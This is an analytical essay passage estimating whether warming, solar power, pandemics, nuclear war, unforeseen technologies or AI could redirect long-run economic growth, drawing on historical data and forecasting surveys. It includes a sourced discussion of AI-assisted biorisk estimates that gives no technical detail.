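Warming could be one of the worst things ever to happen to humanity and still not change its direction. If it killed ten million people every year from 2026 to 2100, the total would be about 750 million, many times the number killed in the two world wars. But in any five-year period it would kill about 50 million, or 0.6% of humanity, far below the 10% threshold for a catastrophe. Births would more than replace those deaths for most of that time, and companies and laboratories in the less affected countries would carry on. The moral case for preventing the deaths would be overwhelming, regardless of the effect on growth.

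Warming would begin a new era only if it broke the institutions that let economies recover. States might fail in several regions at once, or trade in food and fuel might stop for decades. Climate change could also contribute to a war between nuclear powers, which would do the damage far more quickly. Nobody can reliably calculate the chance of any of this, but it is surely above zero and rises with temperature.

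The danger also extends beyond 2100. Every five years of emissions at the present rate add about 0.1°C to peak warming, so another century would add about 2°C and bring temperatures close to 5°C above pre-industrial levels by 2200. However, people would have to be burning fossil fuels at today's rate 170 years from now, which is very hard to imagine given how fast the alternatives are growing.

### The energy transition as a change in its own right

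Solar and wind power have grown faster than the most optimistic forecasts, according to UNEP. Solar output has recently doubled every three years. At that rate, a source that supplied a tenth of the world's electricity would match today's entire supply in ten years. Hanson expects a new growth mode to begin in much this way, but electricity is a small part of the economy, so growth at that pace could not last long.

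The earlier arithmetic for fusion applies here too. Even a thousandfold improvement in energy would raise output once, by between 5% and 41%. Coal mattered more because it freed societies from relying on the energy their land could supply. Solar panels mostly replace energy supplies that rich countries already have. They could do more for poor countries, where electricity shortages still limit production, but catching up with rich countries is not a new growth mode.

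The transition will also move power between states, though less than one might expect. PIK's *A world map of climate policy* (2026) finds that countries highly vulnerable to the end of oil, gas and coal produce 6% of world output, and that the transition affects the economic interests of the United States, Europe and China in surprisingly similar ways. If the vulnerable countries lost half their income, world output would fall by 3%. Such a loss could cause a revolution in a state that depends on oil revenue, while African countries with strong sunlight could gain a great deal from the transition. On Silver's scale, cheap solar power would probably rank beside electricity at level 8, one level short of a transformation. It could rank higher if machines did most of the world's work, because energy would then limit how many of them could run.

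## Could a pandemic or nuclear war redirect history on this scale?

Pandemics and wars can kill much faster than warming, so they are more likely to kill a tenth of humanity within five years. The Black Death came close. To change the direction of history, though, a disaster must also change how the survivors' economies grow. There is evidence on this from several pandemics but none from a large nuclear war.

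### Three pandemics

| Pandemic | Share of world population killed | Economic effect |
|---|---|---|
| Black Death, 1345–53 | about 10% | Output fell at once, and wages later rose in much of Europe |
| Influenza, 1918–20 | about 2–3% | Worst worldwide shock since 1870 apart from the world wars and the Depression |
| Covid-19, 2020–23 | about 0.3% | Deep recession, then an unusually strong recovery |

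The Black Death killed 30% to 50% of the people in Europe and the Middle East within about five years, according to *The Economic Impact of the Black Death* (Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama, 2020). It left buildings, tools and livestock intact, so the survivors had more land and equipment each. At first, however, crops rotted in the fields and prices rose. In England, real wages fell by about 20% in two years, then climbed for roughly a century.

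The 1918 influenza killed about 2% of the world's population according to an estimate reported by CESifo, an economics research network, or 3.3% according to Muehlhauser. A 2% death rate today would kill more than 150 million people. Yet the industrial economy resumed growing after the 1918 pandemic, as it did after both world wars.

Covid-19 was much less deadly. WHO's *World Health Statistics 2026* (2026) estimates that 22.1 million more people died from 2020 to 2023 than expected from earlier trends, about three times the number of reported Covid deaths. By 2025, world income per person was about 10% higher than in 2019, according to the World Bank's *Global recovery* (2026), although more than a quarter of developing economies were still below their 2019 level. The recovery was the strongest from any global recession in over sixty years.

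### Did the Black Death start Europe's growth?

A pandemic may already have helped to redirect history. Some historians argue that the Black Death made labour scarce, which raised wages, weakened serfdom and eventually helped Europe to industrialise.

The effect on wages is the easiest part to explain. When land is the main source of income, fewer people means more land for each. Jedwab and colleagues use a formula for this. If labour and capital can replace land fairly easily, it reduces to

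income after / income before = (1 − φ + φ × √(P/Q))²

If a plague kills 40% of people in an economy where 75% of income comes from land and other natural resources, income per person rises by about 48%. But this gain disappears as the population recovers. English wages began to fall again in the mid-fifteenth century, and incomes in northern Italy declined from the sixteenth century until the nineteenth.

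A lasting gain in income needs some further change. In *How the West "Invented" Fertility Restriction* (2013), Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth argue that the plague led women to marry later. With land abundant, farmers switched from grain to livestock, which gave women more opportunities for paid work. Women therefore delayed marriage and had fewer children, so population growth used up less of the gain in income. They estimate that late marriage reduced births in western Europe by about a third between the fourteenth and eighteenth centuries.

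In *Did the Black Death cause economic development by ‘inventing’ fertility restriction?*, the economic historians Edwards and Ogilvie dispute nearly every step of Voigtländer and Voth's argument. They point out that medieval women did not have to stay single to work with animals, and that historians disagree about whether late marriage in rural England began after the plague. In *Reply to Edwards and Ogilvie*, Voigtländer and Voth (2022) answered that their critics had misunderstood the argument and made basic statistical mistakes. Even if Voigtländer and Voth are right about England, late marriage was not enough to produce growth, because it was also common in parts of central Europe that stagnated.

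Gregory Clark (2016), in *Microbes and Markets*, asks whether the plague did more than change the relative prices of land and labour. Evidence on productivity suggests that for a long time it did not. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, estimate that English productivity did not grow before 1600, two and a half centuries after the plague arrived. This is strong evidence against the idea that scarce labour soon led people to invent better methods, but weaker evidence against a slow effect through marriage and towns.

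Jedwab and colleagues find that European countries with higher plague mortality later had a larger share of their people in towns. However, they compared only 15 countries, and the share of Europeans living in towns rose by only 5 percentage points between 1300 and 1750, compared with 25 points between 1750 and 1910.

The strongest reason for doubt is that the plague had very different effects elsewhere. Serfdom declined in western Europe, but in eastern Europe landowners later imposed it or made it harsher. Income per person fell in Spain, and real wages fell in Cairo. At most, the plague was one of several causes of a transformation that took another four centuries.

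A modern pandemic would probably not help growth in the same way. If land and resources provide 5% of income, as they might in an industrial economy, the formula gives a gain of only 3% from losing 40% of the population. Fertility is already low, and a smaller population would also produce fewer new ideas.

### How often do large epidemics happen?

Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, assembled records of 395 epidemics between 1600 and 1945. They measured each epidemic's intensity, meaning the share of the world's population it killed per year. For the larger epidemics, the chance of exceeding a given intensity follows a simple rule:

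chance of exceeding intensity i ∝ i^(−0.71)

An epidemic ten times as intense is about a fifth as common. Out of 1,000 epidemics above some fairly high intensity, about 195 would exceed ten times that intensity, 38 a hundred times and 7 a thousand times. Epidemics at each tenfold step kill ten times as fast as those at the step below, so if they last equally long, they cause about twice as many deaths in total, and a handful of epidemics cause most of the deaths.

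A few centuries of epidemics are a poor guide to the worst that could happen, because one new epidemic can be larger than all the earlier ones combined. Human height varies much less, since the tallest person in a city is not ten times as tall as the average, and measuring a few hundred people gives a good idea of the extremes.

Marani and colleagues estimate that an epidemic as intense as Covid-19 should now occur about once in 59 years, a yearly chance of 1.7%. They based this on the 2.5 million deaths a year that countries were reporting in 2021. WHO's later estimate works out at 5.5 million a year, and on the same frequency curve an epidemic that intense should occur about once a century. A yearly chance of 1% to 1.7% would mean a chance of about 50% to 70% of at least one more such epidemic by 2100.

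| Intensity | Average interval at the recent rate of outbreaks |
|---|---|
| Covid-19, from reported deaths | 59 years |
| Covid-19, from WHO's estimate | about 100 years |
| Covid-19 if nobody had tried to contain it | 209 years |
| 1918 influenza | 400 years |
| 10% of humanity in five years | about 1,000 years |

The second and last rows extend Marani and colleagues' calculation. The last is much less reliable, because it describes an epidemic about three and a half times as intense as the 1918 influenza, the most intense in their data. In an earlier conference abstract, they estimated that a pandemic killing most of humanity would occur at least once in 12,000 years. The journal article does not repeat that figure, and 350 years of records could hardly support it.

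The data also leave out epidemics that vaccines or effective treatments ended, so the curve probably overstates how deadly a natural epidemic would be today. But people are moving into more animal habitats, which gives new diseases more chances to cross over to humans. Marani and colleagues calculate that if new diseases emerged three times as often, an epidemic like that of 1918 would come about every 127 years instead of every 400.

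### Engineered pathogens and AI

Historical pandemic rates are a poor guide to diseases that people create deliberately. Natural pathogens evolve to spread, and killing their hosts is only a side effect, whereas someone who wanted a catastrophe could design a pathogen to cause one. The frequency of such attacks would depend on how many people could carry them out and wanted to, rather than on contact with animals. Both the frequency and the severity could therefore be far outside the range of the past four centuries.

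AI could increase the number of people able to cause an epidemic. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 leading general forecasters, to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median expert put it at 0.3%. That estimate rose to 1.5% if AI gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems.

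Such an epidemic would happen about once in 330 years at 0.3% a year, and about once in 67 years at 1.5%. Most participants did not expect AI to outperform people on the virology test until after 2030, but it had already done so, according to an article on Wish Pittsburgh. This met part of the condition for the higher estimate, but the mistake also shows that the participants were not well informed about AI.

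*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* reaches a similar result by another method. It estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0% if AI enabled many more science graduates to carry out an attack. It estimates an average of 12,000 additional deaths a year, which implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic.

Neither study is about events that would transform civilisation. An epidemic that killed 100,000 people would kill about 0.001% of humanity, and a catastrophe would have to kill roughly 8,000 times as many. If human-caused epidemics followed Marani's curve, only one in a few hundred would become a catastrophe. Engineered pathogens are worrying because they might not follow it, and no survey or historical record can settle whether they would.

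The best experiment so far found much less effect from AI than the forecasts might suggest. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on tasks that resembled the steps of making a virus. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading AI models with the safety filters switched off.

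Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). But people with AI got further on average, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. A later analysis of all the tasks suggested that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6, so AI may have helped considerably or hindered slightly. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource.

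This is good evidence that models from mid-2025 did not turn beginners into competent virologists. Those models had already beaten experts on written biology tests, so a high test score does not guarantee much practical help. But with so few successes in either group, the trial could easily have missed a modest effect. Current models are much more capable, and the trial did not study trained biologists or government programmes, which would have a better chance than beginners of causing a catastrophe.

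### Nuclear war

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, both the experts and the superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were more likely than biological weapons to cause a catastrophe, according to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*. The tournament predates most of the recent progress in AI, so the ranking may be out of date.

Blast and fire alone would probably not kill a tenth of humanity, or about 820 million people. The largest war that the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) proposes for study involves 2,000 warheads. Each warhead would have to kill about 400,000 people on average to reach that total, and many would be aimed at military sites away from large cities. The global death toll therefore depends mostly on what happens to food supplies.

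Cities burning in a nuclear war would produce soot. Rain removes soot from the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but if intense fires carried it into the stratosphere, it would stay there for years and block sunlight. Temperatures would fall and crops would fail, even in countries far from the war. This is called nuclear winter. The energyskeptic blog post *Environmental effects of nuclear winter* cites estimates of one to five billion deaths, or about 12% to 61% of humanity.

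Ross (2025) reports in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that scientists disagree about how likely this is. Nobody knows how much of a modern city would burn, whether the fires would merge into firestorms, or how high the smoke would rise. Many older studies assumed that the two sides would use tens of thousands of warheads, far more than they now have. The National Academies found large uncertainties at every step from the explosions to the effect on harvests. Their committee did no modelling of its own, gave no death toll and left out radioactive fallout.

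After a nuclear war, the world's cereal stocks could cover a 15% shortfall in harvests for two years, but would last only about seven months if harvests fell by half. Using animal feed to feed people would extend the seven months to nearly two years, but only if governments soon shared food across borders.

### How long would recovery take?

World population is growing by about 0.85% a year. At that rate, the time needed to replace the people lost is

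years = −ln(1 − share killed) / ln(1.0085)

The population would take about 12 years to recover from a 10% loss. This is the usual reason for thinking even a terrible catastrophe would be a brief interruption. But population growth is slowing, and Fernández-Villaverde expects it to stop in about 30 years. The last column of the table assumes that growth falls steadily to zero over that time.

| Share of humanity killed | Recovery at 0.85% growth | Recovery if growth fades over 30 years |
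|---|---|---|
| 3% | 4 years | 4 years |
| 10% | 12 years | 18 years |
| 15% | 19 years | never |
| 40% | 60 years | never |
| 60% | 108 years | never |

With population growth fading, the world could never replace a loss of more than about 12% of its people unless they began having more children. In medieval Europe, survivors who became richer tended to have larger families, which helped the population recover, but in modern societies rising incomes have usually gone with smaller families.

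A permanently smaller population would not by itself begin a new era. Output could recover much sooner than population. If labour's share of income is two thirds and a pandemic leaves all buildings and machines intact, losing 10% of workers lowers output by about 7%, or two and a half years of growth at 3%. Panic and broken supply chains would make the initial fall larger. Losing 10% of researchers would also have a limited effect, slowing income growth from 1% a year to about 0.9% in Jones's equation.

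The Black Death shows that recovery can take far longer than such calculations imply. England had around 5 million people in 1300 and still only about 3 million in 1500. The plague kept returning, and each outbreak undid some of the recovery. Cities recovered faster, regaining their former size by 1500 on average, and Barcelona needed only five years. But they grew mainly by drawing people from the countryside, and migration could not restore the world's population after a global catastrophe.

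### When recovery might fail

Egypt is the clearest medieval example of an economy that did not recover. Most European farmers relied on rain, so when people died, the survivors could abandon the worst fields and keep the best. Egyptian farmers relied on canals and dykes that needed about the same amount of work however many people were alive. If maintenance takes 20 workers out of 100, and 40 of the 100 die, it then takes a third of the survivors. The canals and dykes fell into disrepair, floods damaged the land, and some farmers turned to banditry, which made repairs even harder.

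Modern economies are more like Egypt in this respect. Power grids, water systems and chip factories all need specialists and spare parts, and a network that serves half as many people still needs more than half as much upkeep. Only about a tenth of medieval Europeans lived in towns, so most survivors could grow their own food, which most people today could not do. Richer societies do have more workers they can move out of less essential jobs, and they have written down much more of what they know.

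Nuclear war would probably be harder to recover from than a pandemic that killed the same number of people. It would destroy factories, ports and power stations as well as kill workers, and several years of failed harvests could prevent people from rebuilding. The countries with the largest arsenals also have many of the world's leading laboratories and technology companies.

Repeated attacks with engineered pathogens could redirect history on this scale, though a single attack would not. Survivors of a natural pandemic often have some immunity, but after an engineered one, the knowledge of how to make such a pathogen and people willing to use it might both remain. If each attack killed 10% of humanity and another came every 12 years, the population would never recover even at today's growth rate, and few people would invest in anything that took decades to pay off.

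A disease can also change who holds power by killing some groups and sparing others. European diseases helped Europeans conquer the Americas, where people had never been exposed to them. Many of the societies that lost the most people could not rebuild on their own terms, because outsiders took their land while they were weak. World output eventually grew far beyond its earlier level, but that growth did not restore those societies.

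## How much weight belongs to technologies nobody has foreseen?

People already discuss all the candidates covered so far. The next great change could also come from something nobody has foreseen, and the two previous changes suggest what it might look like beforehand.

People were gathering wild barley and wheat beside the Sea of Galilee about 23,000 years ago, some 11,000 years before farming began in the region. They surely knew that seeds grow into plants, so a forager could have imagined sowing a field. Tax collectors, writing and standing armies would have been far harder to imagine, and they appeared only after people had lived on stored grain for thousands of years.

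The economists who lived through early industrialisation were much better placed to foresee its effects. Adam Smith published *The Wealth of Nations* in 1776, the year James Watt's improved steam engines first went into commercial use. Smith knew Watt and described an earlier steam engine in the book. He nevertheless thought that a country would eventually acquire all the wealth its soil, climate and position allowed, after which wages and profits would both be low. Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population would always press against the food supply. In 1817 David Ricardo predicted that farmers would have to use ever poorer land, and that the rising cost of food would squeeze profits until investment stopped. He hoped this was a long way off, and thought better machinery and imported grain could delay it. Over the nineteenth century Britain's population more than tripled, and its people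 became much richer.

Smith and Ricardo reasoned well from the economies they knew, all of which had depended on land. They had seen the machines but misjudged their consequences. Forecasters today could be surprised in the same way, and a longer list of technologies would not prevent it.

### The record of long-range forecasts

Later forecasters have also been better at naming technologies than at predicting their effects. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared Americans' predictions from that period with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so, and predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. Technical expertise made little difference. Forecasters who expected things to stay the same were right about as often as those who expected change.

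The most famous list appeared in *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. It named 100 innovations as very likely before the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002), eight experts graded each one on a five-point scale, and about 45 passed.

The panel gave its highest marks to cheap worldwide communication, business computers, satellite broadcasts to homes, and the many uses of lasers. It gave its lowest to mining with nuclear explosives, cheap missile defence and human hibernation. Computers and communication stood out among the nine fields that Albright compared. By 1967 engineers already had working computers, lasers and communications satellites, so those forecasts only required existing machines to get better and cheaper, while nobody had a working method of human hibernation.

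Kahn and Wiener were far too confident. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, points out that they gave 25 additional "less likely" innovations odds ranging from five to one against to five to one in favour, a probability of 83%. He thinks the most natural reading is that they considered each of their main 100 innovations likelier than that, though he allows that they may have meant something weaker. On the natural reading, they should have expected at least 83 of the 100 to succeed.

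Reviews of other forecasters differ widely in their conclusions, partly because graders treat vague predictions differently. Karnofsky commissioned Arb Research, a small consultancy, to grade the non-fiction predictions of three science-fiction writers. He chose them because they were famous for their stories rather than for accurate predictions. The table covers predictions made at least 30 years ahead. The first two results columns are based on the same counts but differ in how ambiguous cases are treated.

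| Writer | Correct, leaving out ambiguous cases | Correct, counting those cases as misses | Difficult predictions correct, leaving out ambiguous cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac Asimov | 44% | 35% | 48% |
| Arthur C. Clarke | 47% | 40% | 58% |
| Robert Heinlein | 32% | 28% | 6% |

Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, is impressed by Asimov and unimpressed by Heinlein. Leech (2022), in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, concludes that Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein "weren't great, but weren't terrible either". Both verdicts are fair, but the scores depend on how the predictions are graded. Asimov got 73% of his purely technological predictions right if ambiguous cases are excluded, and 48% if they count as misses. When Spicer, in *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, had an AI model regrade some of Asimov's predictions, it gave seven out of ten the same score,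 and its other scores were generally lower.

Assessments differ most for the futurist Ray Kurzweil. Admirers have credited him with 86% accuracy, but a strict reviewer scored the same list of predictions at only 7%. The reviewer gave 3% to part of a book by the physicist Michio Kaku and 10% to the business writer Patrick Dixon, and blamed their habit of extending exponential trends in fields they did not know well. People inside the software industry did much better, at around 50% in one case. However, the reviewer picked those successes from memory, knowing the outcomes, so Wise's comparison, which counts against expertise, is stronger evidence.

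Predictions also tend to be less accurate the further ahead they look. Karnofsky cites two reviews of predictions that Kurzweil made in 1999. About as many of his predictions for 2009 were right as wrong, but for 2019 the wrong predictions outnumbered the right ones by almost three to one.

None of these scores measures what the forecasters left out. Someone could predict 100 inventions correctly and still miss the one that mattered most.

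### How often do major technologies arrive?

Counting past technologies gives a rough idea of how often a major one appears. *Economic Transformations* (Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar, 2005) lists about two dozen general-purpose technologies from the past 10,000 years, starting with the domestication of plants and animals and including writing, iron and printing. Thirteen of them appeared after about 1750, including the steam engine, the factory system, the internet and biotechnology.

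Thirteen in about 275 years is one every 21 years, so the next 50 years should bring about 2.4. Not all of them would be surprises. Suppose, as a guess, that nobody today could name half of them. That leaves an expected number, m, of about 1.2, and if such technologies arrive at random,

chance of at least one = 1 − e^(−m)

which is 69%. On this reckoning, an important technology that no one now expects will probably appear within 50 years.

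An unforeseen technology is much less likely to change the growth rate. Two dozen technologies have produced two transitions, or one for every twelve. Multiplying m by 1/12 gives about 0.1, and the formula then gives a chance of 9%. The table repeats the calculation for other periods.

| Period used for the count | New general-purpose technologies expected in 50 years | Chance of at least one surprise | Chance that a surprise changes the growth rate |
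|---|---|---|---|
| Past 10,000 years (24) | 0.1 | 6% | 0.5% |
| Since 1750 (13) | 2.4 | 69% | 9% |
| Twentieth century (7) | 3.5 | 83% | 14% |

The middle row is the most reasonable, because far more people do research now than in antiquity, and the twentieth century may have been unusually inventive. But all three rows depend on what counts as a separate technology. The list includes lean production, a way of running factories that Toyota pioneered, alongside writing and the wheel, and it counts railways and steamships separately from the steam engine. Merging those two with the steam engine, and cars and aeroplanes with the internal combustion engine, would leave nine entries since 1750 and about 20 overall. The last figure in the middle row would then be 8%, so this choice makes little difference.

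The one-in-twelve fraction is more doubtful because it rests on only two transitions. Eleven of the thirteen recent technologies came after the steam engine and the factory system, and none of the eleven clearly started a new growth mode. Electricity, cars and computers may have kept industrial growth going when it would otherwise have faded. *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy* (Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, 2016) argues that such technologies can renew growth without causing a slowdown or a surge.

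### Why "something else" gets too little weight

People tend to underestimate causes that are missing from a list. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes the classic demonstration, a 1978 experiment in which college students saw a fault tree, a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start. The full version had six main branches (battery, starting system, fuel, ignition, engine and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems. The students estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch, and on average they gave 7.8 to "other".

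Two other groups saw diagrams with three of the main branches missing. The researchers warned participants that the diagram probably did not cover every possibility. Anyone who noticed what was missing should have moved those failures into "other". The researchers also tested professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience.

| Group and missing branches | Share "other" should have received | Share it received |
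|---|---|---|
| Students: starting system, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Students: battery, fuel, engine | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Mechanics: starting system, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The first group of students moved only about a sixth of the missing failures into "other". Mechanics moved about two fifths, which is still poor for people who repair cars for a living. The rest went to the branches still visible, so batteries and fuel looked more important than they were. In a second study, people who saw a shortened diagram also thought a car was less likely to fail at all.

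A forecaster with a list of AI, brain emulation and genetic engineering could easily make the same mistake, but we can't use the experiment to work out how large a correction to make. The right share for "other" was two to three times what people gave it only because the researchers had removed about half of the known causes, and nobody knows how much is missing from a list of future technologies. The result is still a good reason to estimate the probability of "something else" separately, from past frequencies, instead of giving it whatever the named candidates leave over.

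### A list from 2020

In June 2020 Daniel Kokotajlo, then at AI Impacts, listed nearly 50 developments that might happen before advanced AGI and would matter for it. He called the list a speculative brainstorm. He collected ideas from colleagues, Wikipedia's list of emerging technologies, Kurzweil's predictions and the projects of DARPA, the American military's research agency, then removed those that seemed too implausible or unimportant.

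Much of what is on the list has happened. AI now handles ordinary language well, writes software and proves difficult theorems, all of which he had listed or described. Investment in AI and public attention to it have soared. He suggested that one country might restrict AI research elsewhere by controlling the supply of chips, and in October 2022 the United States limited exports of advanced AI chips to China. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine that year fits his entry for a large war. The list also included a pandemic, but Covid-19 had already begun when he wrote it.

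Other entries have not happened, including a world government, a global economic collapse and factories that build things atom by atom. Several others were almost certain to happen because the list included opposite outcomes, such as both rapid progress and stagnation in computer hardware, and both a rise and a fall in AI investment.

The list's most important omission was a connection between its entries. Kokotajlo listed language software, theorem provers and research tools as separate developments, and described the first as "narrow AI". One kind of system, the large language model, now serves as all three. The list came with a button that generated random futures from the user's probabilities, and he warned that it did not account for such links. Suppose someone had given five of the entries a 30% chance each. If they were independent, the chance of all five would be 0.3^5, or about one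 in 400. If one invention would produce all five, the chance would be 30%.

The list also had no separate entry for falling birth rates, although it included scientific stagnation. A reader soon noticed that it left out better algorithms, and Kokotajlo agreed to add them. But no technology that was wholly unknown in 2020 has transformed anything since. Six years is a short test, and at the rate since 1750, one would expect only about 0.14 surprising general-purpose technologies in that time.

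### Unforeseen dangers

Unforeseen technologies could also do great harm. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimates a 1 in 30 chance that, within a century, unforeseen human-made risks will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential. He gives the same estimate for engineered pandemics, 1 in 10 for AI, and 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change.

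He reasons that if leading scientists in 1930 had been asked to list the dangers of the next hundred years, they would have missed most of those that worry people now. This is probably right. H. G. Wells had described "atomic bombs" in a 1914 novel, but a correct guess is of little use if nobody can tell it apart from the wrong ones.

Ord's number is a judgement, and he says any of his estimates could easily be off by a factor of three in either direction, which gives a range of roughly 1% to 10% per century for unforeseen risks. At a constant rate, his central figure implies a chance of about 1.7% over 50 years. His estimate covers only disasters from which humanity never recovers, so the chance of a new technology causing a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity should be higher.

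### Would it already be visible?

The best argument for giving unforeseen technologies little weight is that major technologies spread slowly. Thomas Newcomen built a working steam engine in 1712, but steam contributed most to British growth between 1850 and 1875. Michael Faraday showed how to generate electricity from magnetism in 1831, but factories reorganised around electric motors only after about 1914. The forerunner of the internet carried its first messages in 1969, a quarter of a century before most people had heard of the internet. If something other than AI were going to replace most human labour by 2046, a prototype should already exist, or at least a laboratory should be working on one.

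Weapons are an exception, because a government can build and use one without waiting for the rest of the economy to change. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938, and the United States dropped two atomic bombs in August 1945. Slow adoption is therefore a much weaker reason to discount unforeseen dangers than to discount unforeseen sources of growth.

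Accounting for this delay lowers the earlier estimate of 9%. If a technology needs 30 years to affect growth after it first appears, only surprises that appear in the next 20 years can affect it within 50, which cuts the chance to about 4%. A 50-year delay would cut it to zero, but AI that sped up invention and manufacturing could shorten the delay and raise the chance again. A chance of a few per cent seems reasonable, though the guess that half of new technologies are surprises could easily be wrong by enough to double or halve it.

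The figure also depends on how broadly one defines the other candidates. To speed up the whole economy, a technology would probably have to replace human labour or greatly improve it. An unexpected way of building intelligent machines would do that, but most people would call it AI. Someone who uses "AI" to mean only today's language models should therefore give more weight to unforeseen technologies than someone who uses it for any machine that can think.

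## What do forecasting panels say, and how far can they be trusted?

Forecasters have answered narrow questions, such as how much AI will matter by 2040, how likely a given disaster is to kill a tenth of humanity, or how fast the American economy will grow. These surveys largely leave out brain emulation and genetic engineering. Nobody appears to have asked a panel to rank those two technologies, AI, climate change, pandemics, nuclear war and unforeseen technologies as causes of the next great change.

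The best-known ranking of global threats comes from the World Economic Forum, which surveys more than 900 experts every year. An overview by the World Academy of Art and Science gives the top five for 2026 as geoeconomic confrontation, misinformation, social polarisation, extreme weather and armed conflict between states. But a trade war could rank first among dangers without changing the long-run growth rate. Such lists also miss some threats. Samotsvety (2024), a team of forecasters, tried to list everything that might lead to an existential catastrophe, added a category for whatever they had missed, and judged that category to be one of the most likely sources of catastrophe.

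Partial surveys can show how the same people compare two similar events and how answers to a repeated question change, but they can't supply a single ranking. The chance that AI's impact will rival agriculture's by 2040 and the chance that nuclear war will kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 concern different dates and kinds of event. The war might also leave the growth trend intact, as the Black Death did.

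### How much will AI matter by 2040?

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel comes closest to a survey about transformation. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly questions the same several hundred computer scientists, AI company staff, economists and policy researchers. It also questions about 60 superforecasters, whose past forecasts on short-run questions were very accurate, and about 1,400 members of the American public. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute asked them how likely AI was to reach each level of the Technological Richter Scale by 2040.

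| Level reached by 2040 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 8 (technology of the century) | 35% | 34% |
| 9 (technology of the millennium) | 24% | 23% |
| 10 (new epoch) | 11% | 8.5% |
| **9 or 10** | **35%** | **31.5%** |

Experts therefore gave AI about one chance in three of being transformative by 2040. These figures are averages, so 11% for level 10 could mean that everyone said 11%, or that a tenth of the panel was nearly certain and the rest thought it almost impossible.

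Both groups had raised their estimates since the summer of 2025. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. Each level on the scale means ten times the impact, so taken literally these are increases of about 60% and 150%. The public's average hardly changed, from 7.18 to 7.25. Individual answers changed much more than the averages did, with 15% of participants going up by more than a full level and 11% going down by more than one.

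The same survey asked about AGI, which it defined strictly. In every mainly non-physical occupation, a commercial system must outperform nine out of ten professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance that it comes before 2039 and a 25% chance that it comes after 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

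The 2050 date is a conditional forecast, because it leaves out the 20% chance that AGI never arrives this century. Multiplying by 80% gives an overall chance of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. On these figures, AGI becomes more likely than not only in the late 2050s. (This is approximate, since the median answers to two questions need not come from the same person.)

Experts gave AI a 35% chance of reaching level 9 or above by 2040, but only about a 20% chance of becoming AGI by then. These forecasts are compatible if AI can transform the economy while still failing at a few occupations, since such an AI would not count as AGI under this definition.

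### Predicting a vote

An early report from the panel misdescribed one of its most quoted results. The Forecasting Research Institute had described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, then asked experts what share of the panel would eventually choose each description as the best match. The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress, which the report wrongly presented as a 23% probability of rapid progress. After readers objected, the institute corrected the wording in the report and in its announcement of the panel. Comments under *Introducing LEAP* record the change.

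The two quantities are related as follows, where p is the probability of rapid progress:

expected share = p × (share who choose "rapid" if it happens) + (1 − p) × (share who choose it anyway)

Suppose 80% of the panel would choose "rapid" if progress were rapid, and 10% would choose it if progress were not. An expected share of 23% then implies a probability of about 19% that progress will be rapid. If 20% would choose "rapid" when progress was not, the implied probability drops to 5%. The AGI question also depends on a vote, but its forecasts give the probability that a majority will agree.

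The three descriptions have another weakness, which the correction did not fix. Even "slow" progress includes AI that handles half of all day-long freelance programming jobs, and robots that unload dishwashers in some homes. Anyone who expected less progress than this still had to count it as "slow".

### Will 2030 look like 2026?

*Transformative AI Faces an Untransformed Economy* (Pethokoukis, 2026) reports a more cautious result from a spring survey by the institute, in which about 80% of economists, AI experts, superforecasters and the public expected life in late 2030 to look "a lot like the world of 2026".

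His description best fits *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), which appeared in March. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* questioned the same groups and used the same three kinds of progress, but this time asked directly for probabilities. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) reports that the average probability of rapid progress was 13% to 18%, depending on the group, which leaves 82% to 87% for slow and moderate progress combined. The 80% figure may be a rough version of that total.

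If so, "a lot like the world of 2026" is misleading. Under moderate progress, AI could do almost any freelance programming job that takes an experienced person five days, and robotaxis could drive anywhere people can. The respondents did expect the economy to stay much the same. The median forecast in every group was that the American economy would grow by 2.5% a year, slightly above most official projections.

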